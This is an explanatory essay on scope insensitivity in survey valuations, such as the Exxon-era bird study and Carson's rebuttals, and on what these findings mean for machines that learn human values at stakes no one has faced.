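# Scope insensitivity and learning human values for stakes no human has faced

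## What is scope insensitivity, and why does it matter to a machine that learns values?

Scope insensitivity is people's tendency to value a good nearly the same however much of it there is. In the best-known case, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992). The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

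The finding was first a problem for economists, who wanted to know whether survey answers could stand in for prices. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to build a machine that learns what people care about by studying their choices. Nearly all the choices available for study involve small quantities, such as one household's money, a few lives or a stretch of river. A powerful machine may have to act on quantities that nobody has ever chosen between, such as the lives of everyone on Earth or of everyone who will ever live. Its designers then need a way to extend what it learned from small quantities to very large ones, and the bird answers offer little help. Taken at face value, they imply that a further 198,000 birds are worth $8. Much of the difficulty is in working out whether people would stand by that implication if someone put it to them.

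### Measuring the response to size

*Scope* is the size of the good or harm being valued, such as the number of birds or lives. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up, usually in money, to obtain a good or prevent a harm. Economists can estimate it for strawberries from what people buy, but nobody sells the survival of migratory birds, so they have to ask people through a survey method called *contingent valuation*. The researcher describes a change that no market trades, and explains who would bring it about and how people would pay for it. Each respondent then gives the maximum they would pay, or says yes or no to a stated price. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method* traces the idea to 1947 and cites a 2011 bibliography with more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries.

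The OECD distinguishes two standards for survey answers. The weaker requires detectably larger payments for larger benefits, and the stricter requires payments to rise in proportion to the benefit. Economists do not generally expect proportional payments, because incomes are limited and the hundredth clean lake may matter less to a person than the first. It is therefore normal for payments to rise somewhat more slowly than benefits, and the dispute is about how much more slowly they should rise.

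*Scope elasticity* puts a number on it. For two scopes S₁ and S₂, and the valuations V₁ and V₂ that a person gives them,

scope elasticity = log(V₂ / V₁) ÷ log(S₂ / S₁).

Suppose a woman would pay $10 to protect 100 hectares of marsh and $20 to protect 10,000 hectares. Her payment doubles while the area grows a hundredfold, so the elasticity is log 2 ÷ log 100, or about 0.15. The elasticity would be 1 if she paid in proportion to the area, which would be $1,000 for the larger one, and 0 if she paid $10 for either. At 0.15, each tenfold increase in area multiplies her payment by roughly 1.4.

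Published elasticities need some care because they may be calculated with a different formula. In *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) credit the measure to the economists Amiran and Hagen and define it through percentage changes, so at an elasticity of 0.4, a 10% improvement in the environment goes with a 4% rise in willingness to pay. For larger jumps, they calculate each percentage from the midpoint of the two values. This agrees with the logarithmic formula over small steps, but for the marsh it gives 0.34 instead of 0.15, because a percentage of the midpoint can never exceed 200. Logarithms have no such limit, so they work better when scope runs from thousands into billions. Dugstad and colleagues also report Amiran and Hagen's proof that standard economic preferences can produce elasticities arbitrarily close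 to zero, so a low elasticity is not by itself proof of a mistake.

An elasticity of this kind compares two points. The *value curve* is the whole function, giving total value for each scope, and four shapes matter most:

- On a **linear** curve every extra life adds the same amount, and the elasticity is 1 throughout.
- A **power** curve, V = a × S^b with b between 0 and 1, has the same elasticity b everywhere.
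- On a **logarithmic** curve each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount, so the elasticity keeps falling as the scope grows.
- A **bounded** curve levels off below a ceiling that no scope can exceed.

The woman's two answers fit a power curve, a logarithmic curve and a bounded curve equally well, but the three curves increasingly diverge beyond 10,000 hectares. Willingness to pay is also only indirect evidence about the value curve. A person cannot pay more than they have, so their payments must eventually flatten even if every life matters equally to them.

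### From a record of choices to a reward function

The case for having machines learn values starts with the difficulty of writing them down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable system whose task is to rid a human body of cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't forbid stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Programmers could add those prohibitions, but they would have to think of every other one as well. In *value learning*, the machine instead infers what people care about from their choices, answers or other behaviour, so that it can act on what it infers.

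The learner takes a record of a person's choices and produces a *reward function*, its numerical representation of what the person values, which scores one outcome above another. The value curve is the part of the reward function that shows how the score changes when only the scope changes. To infer a reward function from choices, the designers must assume a *planner*, a model of how the person turns a reward function into choices, including any biases. The planner is easy to overlook because the most natural one, in which the person always picks what they value most, hardly looks like an assumption.

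Suppose the planner pays exactly what each area of marsh is worth to her. Then the first 100 hectares are worth ten cents each and the other 9,900 about a tenth of a cent each. Now suppose instead that she pictures one marsh, puts a price on the feeling it arouses, and adds a little because 10,000 sounds like a lot. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, explain the answers to the bird question in much this way. In that case, her payments reflect how she feels about marshes and show almost nothing about how much more a larger one matters to her. A reward function that values every hectare equally would then fit everything she did. Watching her make more choices of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, and researchers have since proved a general form of this problem.

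The technical field closest to this is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. According to the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, much of this work aims at imitation, which can at best match human performance. An imitator would reproduce people's flat responses to scope, and would offer about $80 for any number of birds. To do better than the people it learns from, a machine needs some account of where they go wrong. In the discussion beneath the essay, its author calls this a "mistake model" and says that one proposal hard-codes an assumption about humans that could be false.

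### Narrow and ambitious learning

How much of the value curve a machine needs to learn depends on its job. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explainers on mathematics and AI, describes two extremes. A narrow learner picks up the immediate aims behind what a person is doing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a software bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner learns the person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could go on pursuing the person's goals if they died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation that people would have wanted.

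A narrow learner that drafts a county's conservation budget needs the value curve only for the amounts of marsh the county has, and officials can correct its errors. An ambitious learner needs the whole curve, so its designers would have to settle questions in population ethics (how to weigh the number of people who exist against how well they live) and decide which creatures count at all. The Arbital essay says it is unclear how anyone would solve this even with unlimited computing power, and expresses doubt that many of these cases have a unified notion of "what I want".

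The same author still expects narrow learning to achieve more than it first appears to. A machine could learn that people want to keep effective control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand their own wishes better, and it could serve those aims without judging how many lives outweigh how many others. This has the advantage of leaving the hardest part of the curve for later. But the author also concedes that narrow learning may fall short, because people will eventually want to use machine plans that are far better than their own over the long run. The boundary is also not firm in practice, since a system with a narrow job, such as allocating vaccine doses, could still make decisions that trade off millions of lives.

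### Three questions about scope

Discussions of scope insensitivity often conflate how people respond to scope, how they would want to respond on reflection, and how a machine acting for them should respond.

Surveys and experiments provide evidence of how people do respond, but researchers dispute what that evidence means. Kahneman and colleagues hold that a dollar answer expresses an attitude, roughly how strongly someone likes or dislikes something, and that it is a mistake to read it as a preference in the economist's sense. If they are right, a respondent who writes "$80" is not reporting how the value of birds depends on their number, and a learner that treats the answer as such a report misreads its data.

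A survey of quick answers cannot settle what people would want on reflection. Under one definition in the Arbital essay, an outcome is valuable to the extent that a person would judge it so "after extensive deliberation". Someone who learns that they would pay the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 might decide that the second figure was too low, or that the first was too high. They might also keep both, because they meant to support a cause, not to pay for each bird. Reflection need not lead everyone, or even one person, to a single answer. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author accepts that a person's considered goals could depend on which of two convincing arguments they heard. A second participant hopes that the possible outcomes would at least cluster around what the person already finds most important. Neither offers evidence, and which of them is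 right would matter a good deal for scope in particular.

Soares points out that knowing what someone intended does not compel anyone to act on it. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. Designers must therefore build a machine to act on what it learns about people, and choose which of those things it should act on. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) treats the choice of which values a machine should learn as an ethical question, separate from how the learning works. For scope insensitivity, someone has to decide whether the machine follows people's habits or their considered judgment, whose judgment that is, and how cautious to be while the answer is unclear.

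Many bad arguments move from one of these to another without justification. That people offer $88 to save 200,000 birds does not show that a machine should treat most of those birds as nearly worthless. Even if the flat answers are a mistake, that would not show that the machine should multiply the value of one bird by the number of birds, since an error in people's answers is not evidence for any particular way that value should grow with number.

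### Why very large stakes are a special case

People mostly manage the unfamiliar choices they face. *Large stakes*, meaning outcomes that affect a whole civilisation or astronomically many lives, are different partly because researchers cannot check people's valuations of them, as they usually can with ordinary valuations. In a later foreword to the study by Desvousges and colleagues, co-author Kevin Boyle recalls two early comparisons of survey answers with real cash sales. For deer-hunting permits, three experiments found errors of 25, 33 and 0 percent, and for strawberries the survey and the sales did not differ significantly. Boyle adds that these results do not show that a survey about national water quality would be accurate, because people have no experience of buying that. People have at least swum in rivers and paid water bills, but nobody has comparable experience of choosing between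 one billion lives and ten billion, and researchers cannot hold a cash sale to check the answers.

Better data collection might not fill the gap. *What is ambitious value learning?* supposes that designers can place a person in any simulated world, with false memories to match, and watch what the person does. In principle, this would yield choices at any scope. A commenter objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so the choices would no longer reveal what the original person cares about. The author replied that, if so, the idea of finding a person's true utility function (another name for the reward function) is in trouble. A person given memories of a lifetime spent deciding the fate of billions would be very different from anyone now alive.

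People also lack feedback on their judgments about very large stakes. A hunter who pays too much for a permit finds out during the season and offers less the next year, but someone who badly misjudges how much a billion lives matter compared with a million never finds out, because the mistake doesn't affect their own life. There may also be no chance to correct a decision, since nobody would survive an error that ends in extinction. Some decisions on this scale will unfold slowly enough for people to correct them, but a designer cannot count on that.

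A machine that searches for the best available plan can also favour outcomes unlike any that humans have experienced. Soares describes outcomes by how many human-shaped things appear happy, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. Almost all human experience falls within a small range of these outcomes, where the happy-looking things are real people about two metres tall. The highest counts lie far outside that range, in outcomes with vast numbers of tiny imitations that have little moral worth. If the reward function rises with the count, the machine will favour plans that produce the largest numbers it can reach, and there is no record of human choices at that scale.

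One open problem Soares lists is how a system could recognise the dimensions on which its training data contain little information, and then ask its operators about them. A system should be able to recognise scope as such a dimension fairly easily, since it can check that its records contain no choice between one billion lives and ten billion. Getting a useful answer from its operators is harder, because they may respond to billions of lives much as the survey's respondents did to birds.

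## How strongly do stated valuations respond to size?

### The bird survey

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Exxon hired Desvousges and colleagues to study whether surveys could put a reliable price on that kind of damage. One of the team had read in a newspaper that more birds died in waste-oil holding ponds along the Central Flyway, one of the four main US migration routes for waterfowl, than in the spill. The team chose the ponds as the subject of the survey because they were easy to explain and less emotional than the spill. Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass "such a simple test".

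Respondents read that about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 waterfowl had died in the ponds in 1989, depending on which of three otherwise identical versions they received. The versions described these deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl, respectively. A proposed federal rule, which the researchers had invented, would make owners cover their ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on in higher prices. The researchers asked for the most that the household "would agree to pay each year" to prevent that number of deaths.

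The team tested drafts on 199 people. Some of them worried that children might fall into the ponds, so the final version placed the ponds in remote areas. In focus groups, many people guessed what a programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, so the team added a line to focus them on its worth.

In May and June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two malls in the Atlanta area, which lies outside the flyway. They gave each person one of the three versions at random, and 398, 408 and 399 people completed them. The researchers discarded 29 percent of the answers. Most of these were not numbers, or were zeros from people who objected to the question, for instance because they thought the oil companies should pay. The researchers also removed answers above a quarter of the household's income and 31 statistical outliers, nearly all of them $1,000 or more. The remaining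 288, 286 and 281 answers had means of $80, $78 and $88, which are the figures later writers usually quote. The median was $25 in all three groups.

Calculated from those means, the scope elasticity between 2,000 and 200,000 birds is log(88/80) ÷ log(100), or about 0.02. Calculated from the medians, it is zero. A few very large answers can change a mean substantially, so the researchers also published results from other ways of cleaning the data, and the same formula applies to each.

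| Answers included | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds | Scope elasticity, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, outliers removed | $80 | $78 | $88 | 0.02 |
| Outliers kept | $162 | $127 | $134 | −0.04 |
| Top and bottom 5% removed | $79 | $92 | $90 | 0.03 |
| Top and bottom 10% removed | $47 | $63 | $62 | 0.06 |

The elasticity of stated valuations with respect to the number of birds stays close to zero however the data are cleaned. With the outliers kept, the smallest number of birds received the highest average valuation.

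Two statistical tests compared the full spread of answers between each pair of groups and found no significant differences, with p-values between 0.15 and 0.46. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the number of birds made no difference.) The researchers also predicted the average payment from respondents' characteristics. One model gave $59, $59 and $71, with no significant differences. Another gave $81, $80 and $123, and the effect of the largest number of birds was borderline significant. The researchers preferred the first model because it fitted better, although neither explained much of the variation.

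The researchers calculate in a footnote to the monograph that the rise to $71 would have been statistically significant if each group had contained roughly 700 to 1,000 people. Any effect of the number of birds was too small to detect with about 280 widely scattered answers per group, so the survey does not show that there was no effect.

The same team ran a second experiment that later writers have mostly ignored. Some shoppers said what they would pay for a network of local centres that would prevent 90 percent of the damage from oil spills below 50,000 gallons. Others valued the same centres plus regional ones, which would also prevent 75 percent of the damage from larger spills. People offered an average of $144 for the smaller programme and $95 for the larger one. There was also no increase for the larger programme when people answered yes or no to a stated price, but the two question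 formats produced very different amounts. When asked directly, 34 percent of people agreed to pay $1,000, while only 3 percent named a figure that high when they chose their own.

### Who paid for the early evidence

According to Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Exxon also sponsored two of the other experiments that critics of contingent valuation cite most often. One is a study of wilderness areas by Peter Diamond and colleagues, and the other is David Schkade and John Payne's repeat of the bird survey. Carson adds that Diamond, Desvousges, Kahneman and others testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies before the government panel that reviewed the method. A survey that found a high value for an unspoiled coast could add a great deal to the damages a company had to pay.

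The bird researchers differ on how closely Exxon was involved. In his foreword to the 2010 edition, Boyle writes that the team chose its lines of investigation "without any pressure or guidance from Exxon". In the preface to the same edition, Desvousges says he answered a request for proposals that listed ideas Exxon wanted researched, and he thanks the people he worked with at Exxon for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". The government's lawyers had hired Boyle first, and he changed sides under an agreement that let an economist move from Exxon's side to the government's.

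This is a good reason to check the Exxon studies carefully, but it doesn't make their numbers wrong. The researchers published enough detail for opponents to reanalyse the results, and Carson did. He wasn't neutral either, since he was an author of many of the surveys whose reliability was in dispute.

### Lakes, rescue equipment and wilderness

The idea that people ignore scope in survey answers predates the oil spill. Kahneman presented it at a government workshop in 1984, using a telephone survey about fishing in Ontario. People said how much tax they would pay to maintain the fishing in the whole province and in two of its regions, Muskoka and Haliburton. He concluded that they would pay almost as much for one region as for all of Ontario.

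This became one of the most cited findings in the field, although the evidence was thin, since Kahneman published a graph and no statistical test. Carson read the amounts off the graph and found that people would pay about 50 percent more for the whole province than for Muskoka. He objects that this is not "only slightly higher", as Kahneman and his co-author Jack Knetsch later put it. He is right that the difference is not negligible, but the finding is still striking if the province has many times more lakes than Muskoka. With a hundred times as many, for example, a 50 percent increase would mean an elasticity of about 0.09.

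In 1992 Kahneman and Knetsch published a further experiment on what they called *embedding*, in which the price that people put on something depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. They telephoned three groups. One group first priced a broad set of environmental services, and then said how much of that total should go to disaster preparedness, and how much to rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third priced only the rescue equipment. Carson reproduces the average answers:

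| Service | Started with environmental services (66 people) | Started with disaster preparedness (78 people) | Rescue equipment only (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The bottom row shows that the same rescue equipment is valued at $123 alone and $14 as the last item in a sequence. This is the more dramatic result, but it doesn't test scope, because the equipment is the same each time. Carson argues that economic theory predicts it. Someone who has already committed money to a broad programme has less left to spend, and may have less need for a narrower one. That is a reasonable defence of the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish that the value should fall ninefold. Anyone who wants to learn what rescue equipment is worth to people also has to know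 what else they had in mind when they priced it.

The scope test compares the groups' first answers, which were $136, $152 and $123. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) report in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* that Kahneman and Knetsch found no significant difference between these and concluded that how much a service included had no discernible effect on its price. Carson replies that the first group had little reason to think that "environmental services" covered disaster preparedness. The other two services were more clearly nested, and the larger one had the higher median, $50 against $25. Each group had fewer than 80 people, so these figures are weak evidence for either side.

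In the wilderness study, Diamond and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to protect one of three areas in the western United States from commercial logging. The areas covered 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. The researchers reported no significant difference between the payments (p = 0.42), but their test checked only whether the three groups differed and ignored the order of the areas by size. Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the data with a model in which payments could rise with acreage, and found a significant increase (p = 0.01). The data were also compatible with payments in strict proportion to area. But the largest area was less than twice the size of the smallest, so we learn little from the result about how payments change over wider ranges.

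In a more useful comparison from the same study, one group offered an average of $28.54 to protect the largest of the three areas, which held about a tenth of the total wilderness acreage, and another offered $78.90 to protect all 57 areas. The increase is statistically solid, with an elasticity of about 0.44 by acreage. *Scope Insensitivity*, a widely read online essay, reports that people would pay only 28 percent more for 57 areas than for one. It cites a chapter by Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard, and McFadden also worked for Exxon on the spill. Carson's figures, which come with sample sizes and standard errors, imply an increase of 176 percent. Rounding cannot explain the difference, and the 28 percent figure should not be repeated as though it were the only one.

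### The case for the defence

Carson accepts that surveys can produce valuations that don't rise with the size of the good, but he disputes that they must. He mostly blames bad design. Respondents may not understand what the researcher is offering, may doubt that anyone will deliver it, or may take a small programme as a symbol of a larger one. If so, clearer surveys should find that people say they would pay more for larger goods.

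To show that stated valuations respond to size, Carson searched for studies that had asked separate groups about different amounts of the same good. Diamond and the economist Jerry Hausman had written in 1994 that they knew of no such tests from defenders of contingent valuation. Carson lists 31 studies that found an effect of scope, on topics including deaths in car accidents, hospital waiting times, marine litter and the extinction of sea turtles. All the effects are significant at the 10 percent level, and most at the 5 percent level. He gives most weight to two large surveys that used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, one of them about mining in Australia's Kakadu Conservation Zone. Both rejected the hypothesis that valuations stay the same regardless of amount at the 0.1 percent level.

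The list shows that people don't always ignore scope. It is less informative about how often they do, because it includes only studies that found an effect, and Carson describes the failures separately as a handful. Heberlein and colleagues cite the same review but count 22 studies, of which four found no effect of scope and two gave mixed results. They think even a few exceptions are troubling, and ask what would become of the theory of gravity if one dropped rock in five landed on the ceiling. Carson was an author of six of the 31 studies on the list, and two others are Exxon experiments whose original authors had reported no effect.

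One of those two is Schkade and Payne's repeat of the bird survey, in which respondents thought aloud as they answered, with an interviewer in the room. The average payments were $84, $62 and $122, from groups of only 28 to 30 people, and the differences were not significant. Carson points out that two answers above $600 distorted the averages. Without them, the averages rise steadily, from $54 to $62 to $88. He also fitted a model to the logarithm of each payment, which reduces the pull of large answers, and found a significant increase with the number of birds. His estimate implies that a typical payment roughly doubles when the number of birds grows a hundredfold, so the defence's own reading of the data gives an elasticity of about 0.15.

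Carson objects that shoppers filled in the original bird survey themselves, in a setting that gave them little reason to pay close attention, and that nearly half of them were in their twenties. Their income and attitudes barely predicted their payments, which he considers a warning sign in any survey. After removing the top and bottom tenth of the answers, he finds a significant relationship between payments and the share of the bird population saved. Desvousges and colleagues had already objected that trimming both ends makes little sense when answers are this lopsided. Carson notes that the trimmed averages still don't rise steadily, and concedes that anyone willing to trust a quick shopping-mall survey should probably count this one as evidence of insensitivity.

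The survey's designers had a fair answer to the complaint about malls. They were comparing groups of shoppers, not estimating what the American public would pay, and random assignment makes the groups comparable even if shoppers are unusual people. But random assignment doesn't help if people in a hurry answer more crudely than they would after some thought. The percentages may be another weakness. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages ("much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds and "less than 1 percent" for 20,000) and not to the numbers of birds would have seen hardly any difference between the two.

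Carson sees a similar flaw in the oil-spill experiment, because the larger programme had a lower success rate. The objection has some force, since people may have focused on the 75 percent figure. But the larger programme included everything in the smaller one, at the same 90 percent success rate, so a careful reader had no reason to value it less.

Redesigning a survey can change its result. Carson describes a survey by Douglas Krieger about information on toxic substances in fish, whose pilot version showed no difference between a partial and a complete programme. A clearer version did show one, which supports the view that confusion causes some insensitivity to scope. But counting successes can mislead, because researchers who keep revising a survey until larger amounts draw larger payments will eventually pass the test, whether or not they have come closer to what people value. The form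 of the question also matters, though Carson finds no clear pattern. In a survey about pesticide risks on grapefruit, the effect of scope was significant when people chose from a card of possible payments but not when they said yes or no to a price. In a survey about Australian forests, yes-or-no questions detected more differences than questions that let people name their own figure.

### Asking one person about several sizes

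The tests described so far compare different people, each of whom sees one size. Researchers can also ask the same person about several sizes, and Carson reports that people then almost always give different answers for different sizes. Kahneman had argued that such answers prove little, since a person who has just priced a small size will name a higher price for a large one merely to look consistent.

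A survey about Mono Lake in California suggests that people sometimes consider more than the size of a change. Respondents priced three successive rises in the lake's water level. They valued the first highly and the second even more, but they put little value on the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers. Adding a little for each extra foot of water would not have produced this pattern. The survey shows that people can understand what a change involves when its consequences are described, which is a different skill from judging how much more 200,000 is than 2,000.

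Boyle thinks that the comparison between separate groups is an unusually hard test. Shoppers in a real market can compare alternatives side by side, while a respondent who sees only one number has nothing to compare it with. Partly for this reason, many economists have moved to *choice experiments*, in which people choose between options that differ in size and price. Boyle cites a study by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato that found more sensitivity to scope in a choice experiment than in a parallel contingent valuation survey. But he also cites evidence that choice experiments may overstate what people would really pay by more than contingent valuation surveys do.

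### Goods people use and goods they only care about

Few people in Atlanta would ever see a duck on the Central Flyway. Their payments reflect what economists call *nonuse* or *passive use* value, the value someone places on a thing without using it. Kahneman first suggested that answers about goods people use express economic values while answers about other goods express ideology, though he later rejected nearly all contingent valuation figures. Desvousges and colleagues also aimed their criticism at nonuse values. The distinction matters here because almost everything at stake in the far future or on the scale of a civilisation is something the respondent will never use.

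Carson finds no sign of the difference. Of the 31 studies on his list, 19 concern goods with substantial passive use value, such as old-growth forests, spotted owls and litter on distant beaches. This is good evidence that people's answers can respond to scope even for things they will never use. It does not show that they respond as strongly as they do for things they use, because the list records only whether each effect was significant, not how large it was.

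Survey answers about goods that people use can also be checked against behaviour. Economists can estimate what a cleaner lake is worth from how far people travel to reach it, or from the price of nearby houses. Carson and colleagues collected 616 comparisons between such estimates and survey answers, from 83 studies, and found correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. This suggests that the surveys are about as sensitive to scope as people's behaviour is. Answers about the survival of birds that a person will never see can't be checked this way, even if they look equally sensitive to scope, because the person does nothing that would reveal how much they value the birds' survival.

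Carson draws further support from reviews that pool many surveys. One, by Kerry Smith and Laura Osborne, found that the amount people would pay for clearer air in national parks varied systematically with the size of the improvement. He also notes that contingent valuation figures range from less than $1, for ten clearer winter days at the Grand Canyon, to about $5,000, for an arthritis treatment. That range refutes the jibe that every survey produces about $30, but it is weaker evidence of sensitivity to size than it looks, because people could value the Grand Canyon and arthritis treatment differently and still not distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000.

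### The government's test, and how much response is enough

In 1989, a US appeals court ruled that damages for pollution could include nonuse values wherever these could be reliably measured, but it did not define "reliably". The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then appointed a panel, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to judge whether surveys could measure these values reliably. The panel reported in 1993.

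The bird survey was one of the few studies the panel mentioned, and Desvousges says it figured prominently in the panel's decision to require a *scope test*. The test requires anyone measuring nonuse values by survey to ask independent groups about different amounts of damage and check whether the answers change. Desvousges says this requirement fundamentally changed how economists design such surveys. The panel also recommended yes-or-no questions, as in a referendum, and these have since become the norm.

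Economists have usually treated the scope test as asking only whether people will pay significantly more for more of a good. That is a weak standard, because statistical significance depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the effect. With a thousand people in each group and the same averages, the bird survey's rise from $59 to $71 would have been significant and the survey would have passed, but its elasticity would still have been about 0.04. A small survey can also fail the test by missing a large effect. Carson says of the Ontario figures that there is no point in running an experiment that cannot detect a difference of 50 percent.

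In 1993, Diamond proposed stricter tests that predict how large the difference should be as well as its direction. Carson objects that such predictions depend on strong assumptions about people's preferences. In his example from the bird survey, Diamond had to assume that people care equally about keeping a number of birds from dying in oil and about adding the same number of birds to the population. Many people would reject that, because they care how the birds die or who caused the deaths. Smith and Osborne showed that Diamond's prediction need not hold under a slightly more flexible description of preferences.

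Carson's test accepts nearly any increase in stated value, however small, but Diamond's could classify people as inconsistent when they merely have preferences that he did not allow for. Setting the right standard for a given good requires some independent knowledge of how its value grows with its size, which the surveys were meant to supply.

In some cases people may even have good reason to pay less for more. In a study in northern Wisconsin, Heberlein and colleagues asked people to price an increase in the wolf population from about 200 to either 300 or 800. They argue that people can like or know a part better than the whole, and will then offer more for the part. A resident who welcomes some wolves but fears 800 of them would fail a scope test without making any mistake. The same could be true of someone who loves one chain of lakes they know well but has little feeling for the 2,300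 or so other lakes in the area.

Disbelief can have a similar effect. In a survey by Richard Ready, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve three quarters of them, probably because they did not believe anyone could save them all. Carson considers this a general problem with very large programmes. If someone thinks a promise to save 200,000 birds is half as likely to succeed as a promise to save 2,000, the larger promise increases the number of birds they expect to be saved by a factor of fifty rather than a hundred. The problem would presumably grow with the size of the promise.

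Boyle wrote in 2010 that it remained difficult to establish whether the values estimated in contingent valuation studies respond to scope.

### How large the responses are

Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate the size of the response from its statistical significance. The best example is a study of drinking water by Carson and Robert Mitchell. *Scope Insensitivity* reports that when the stated risk from chlorinated water rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23. The essay presents this as a failure to respond to scope, because the risk grew about 600 times and the payment only four times. Carson lists a drinking-water survey by the same two researchers, very likely this one, among the successes because the payments rose significantly. Both descriptions are correct, since the elasticity is log(15.23/3.78)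 ÷ log(2.43/0.004), or about 0.22, which is well above zero but far below one.

The same calculation puts the other studies on a common scale:

| Study | Increase in scope | Change in average payment | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird survey | 100 times as many birds | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Bird survey repeated, thinking aloud | 100 times as many birds | $84 to $122 | 0.08 |
| Drinking water | about 600 times the risk | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.22 |
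| Wilderness, one area and all 57 | about 10 times the acreage | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 |

These four comparisons come from a large literature and were chosen because they are well known and report the necessary numbers, so their average is not meaningful. They also differ in the good being valued, the range of sizes and how the question was asked, and any of these could account for the spread in results. In other studies, researchers have detected no response to size at all. The essay cites work by Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene in which a tenfold change in the number of human lives saved made no difference to people's answers.

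The evidence suggests that payments often rise with scope, but usually by much less than in proportion, and sometimes not measurably. This rules out both a learner that assumes people always ignore size and one that reads proportional values directly from their answers. The wide range between these extremes matters more as the stakes grow. If the elasticity stayed constant over a millionfold increase, from a thousand lives to a billion, which no survey has tested, the total value would rise by about a third at an elasticity of 0.02 and more than 400 times at 0.44.

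## Why do valuations stay flat, and does the reason reveal a value?

The same flat answers could come from people who don't care about the extra birds, or from people who care a good deal but don't know how to express that in dollars, so a learner needs to know why the answers are flat. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, found 13 explanations in the literature on environmental surveys alone. Several concern the researchers' methods, such as recruiting too few people or choosing an unsuitable statistical model. The explanations below mostly concern the respondents themselves.

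### Nobody priced both numbers

Because each shopper in the bird survey saw only one number, the flat averages suggest only that people who saw 2,000 would have offered about the same if they had seen 200,000 instead. Nobody in the survey said the two outcomes were equally good, and probably few people would.

Equal averages can also hide opposite responses. If half of the respondents would pay more for a larger number and half would pay less, as might happen with wolves, the average could stay the same even though everyone responds to the number. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of water quality in California that found a clear response to scope once the analysis allowed people's preferences to differ. So a learner has to infer how one person would have answered both questions, and then what that person would think of the two answers together.

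### One bird stands for all of them

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people judge a group by picturing a typical member and judging that member instead. The bird survey probably brings to mind a single exhausted bird covered in oil. How people feel about this image determines how much they would pay, and the image is the same whether 2,000 birds are dying or 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues call this *extension neglect*, meaning that a group's size has little influence on how people judge it unless something draws attention to the size.

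Much of their evidence comes from research other than environmental surveys. People who look back on a painful medical procedure give little weight to how long it lasted. Adding some milder pain at the end can even make the procedure seem less bad, although it increases the total pain. People also pay too little attention to sample size when judging how strong a piece of evidence is.

In their most informative experiment on the environment, people read that a species in a coastal preserve had declined by some percentage, such as dolphins by 50 percent. The researchers varied the appeal of the species and the size of the decline. Some people rated the importance of the problem. Others had $40 intended for a general environmental fund and said how much of it they would divert to restoring that species.

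If people cared about each animal, the two effects should multiply, so a steeper decline should add more dollars for a loved species than for an unloved one. Instead, the effects added almost perfectly:

payment = feeling about the typical animal + allowance for the size of the loss.

Suppose a man would give $12 for dolphins and $4 for a dull fish after a mild decline. Under the additive rule, a severe decline might raise these to $15 and $7. If he multiplied instead, the same rise for dolphins would raise the fish only to $5. The importance ratings alone would be weak evidence for addition, because people who multiply but rate on something like a logarithmic scale would also give ratings that look additive. The dollar amounts are harder to explain that way. But the experiment used percentages, so it didn't test how people respond to counts of animals, and nobody could give more than $40.

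If this account is right, a learner can infer from the payments that the man prefers dolphins to the fish and considers a larger loss worse. As with the woman and the marsh, it can't infer how much worse.

Kahneman and colleagues go too far in saying that insensitivity to scope is inevitable in surveys of this kind and that better instructions won't remove it. They themselves report that people take account of size when it is easy to notice and interpret, and the clearer surveys that Carson collected found larger payments for larger goods.

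### Paying for the feeling of having helped

Kahneman and Knetsch concluded from their 1992 experiment with rescue equipment that people who put a price on a public good are buying moral satisfaction, which economists call *warm glow*. If saving 2,000 birds gives someone as much moral satisfaction as saving 200,000, they have no reason to pay more for the larger number.

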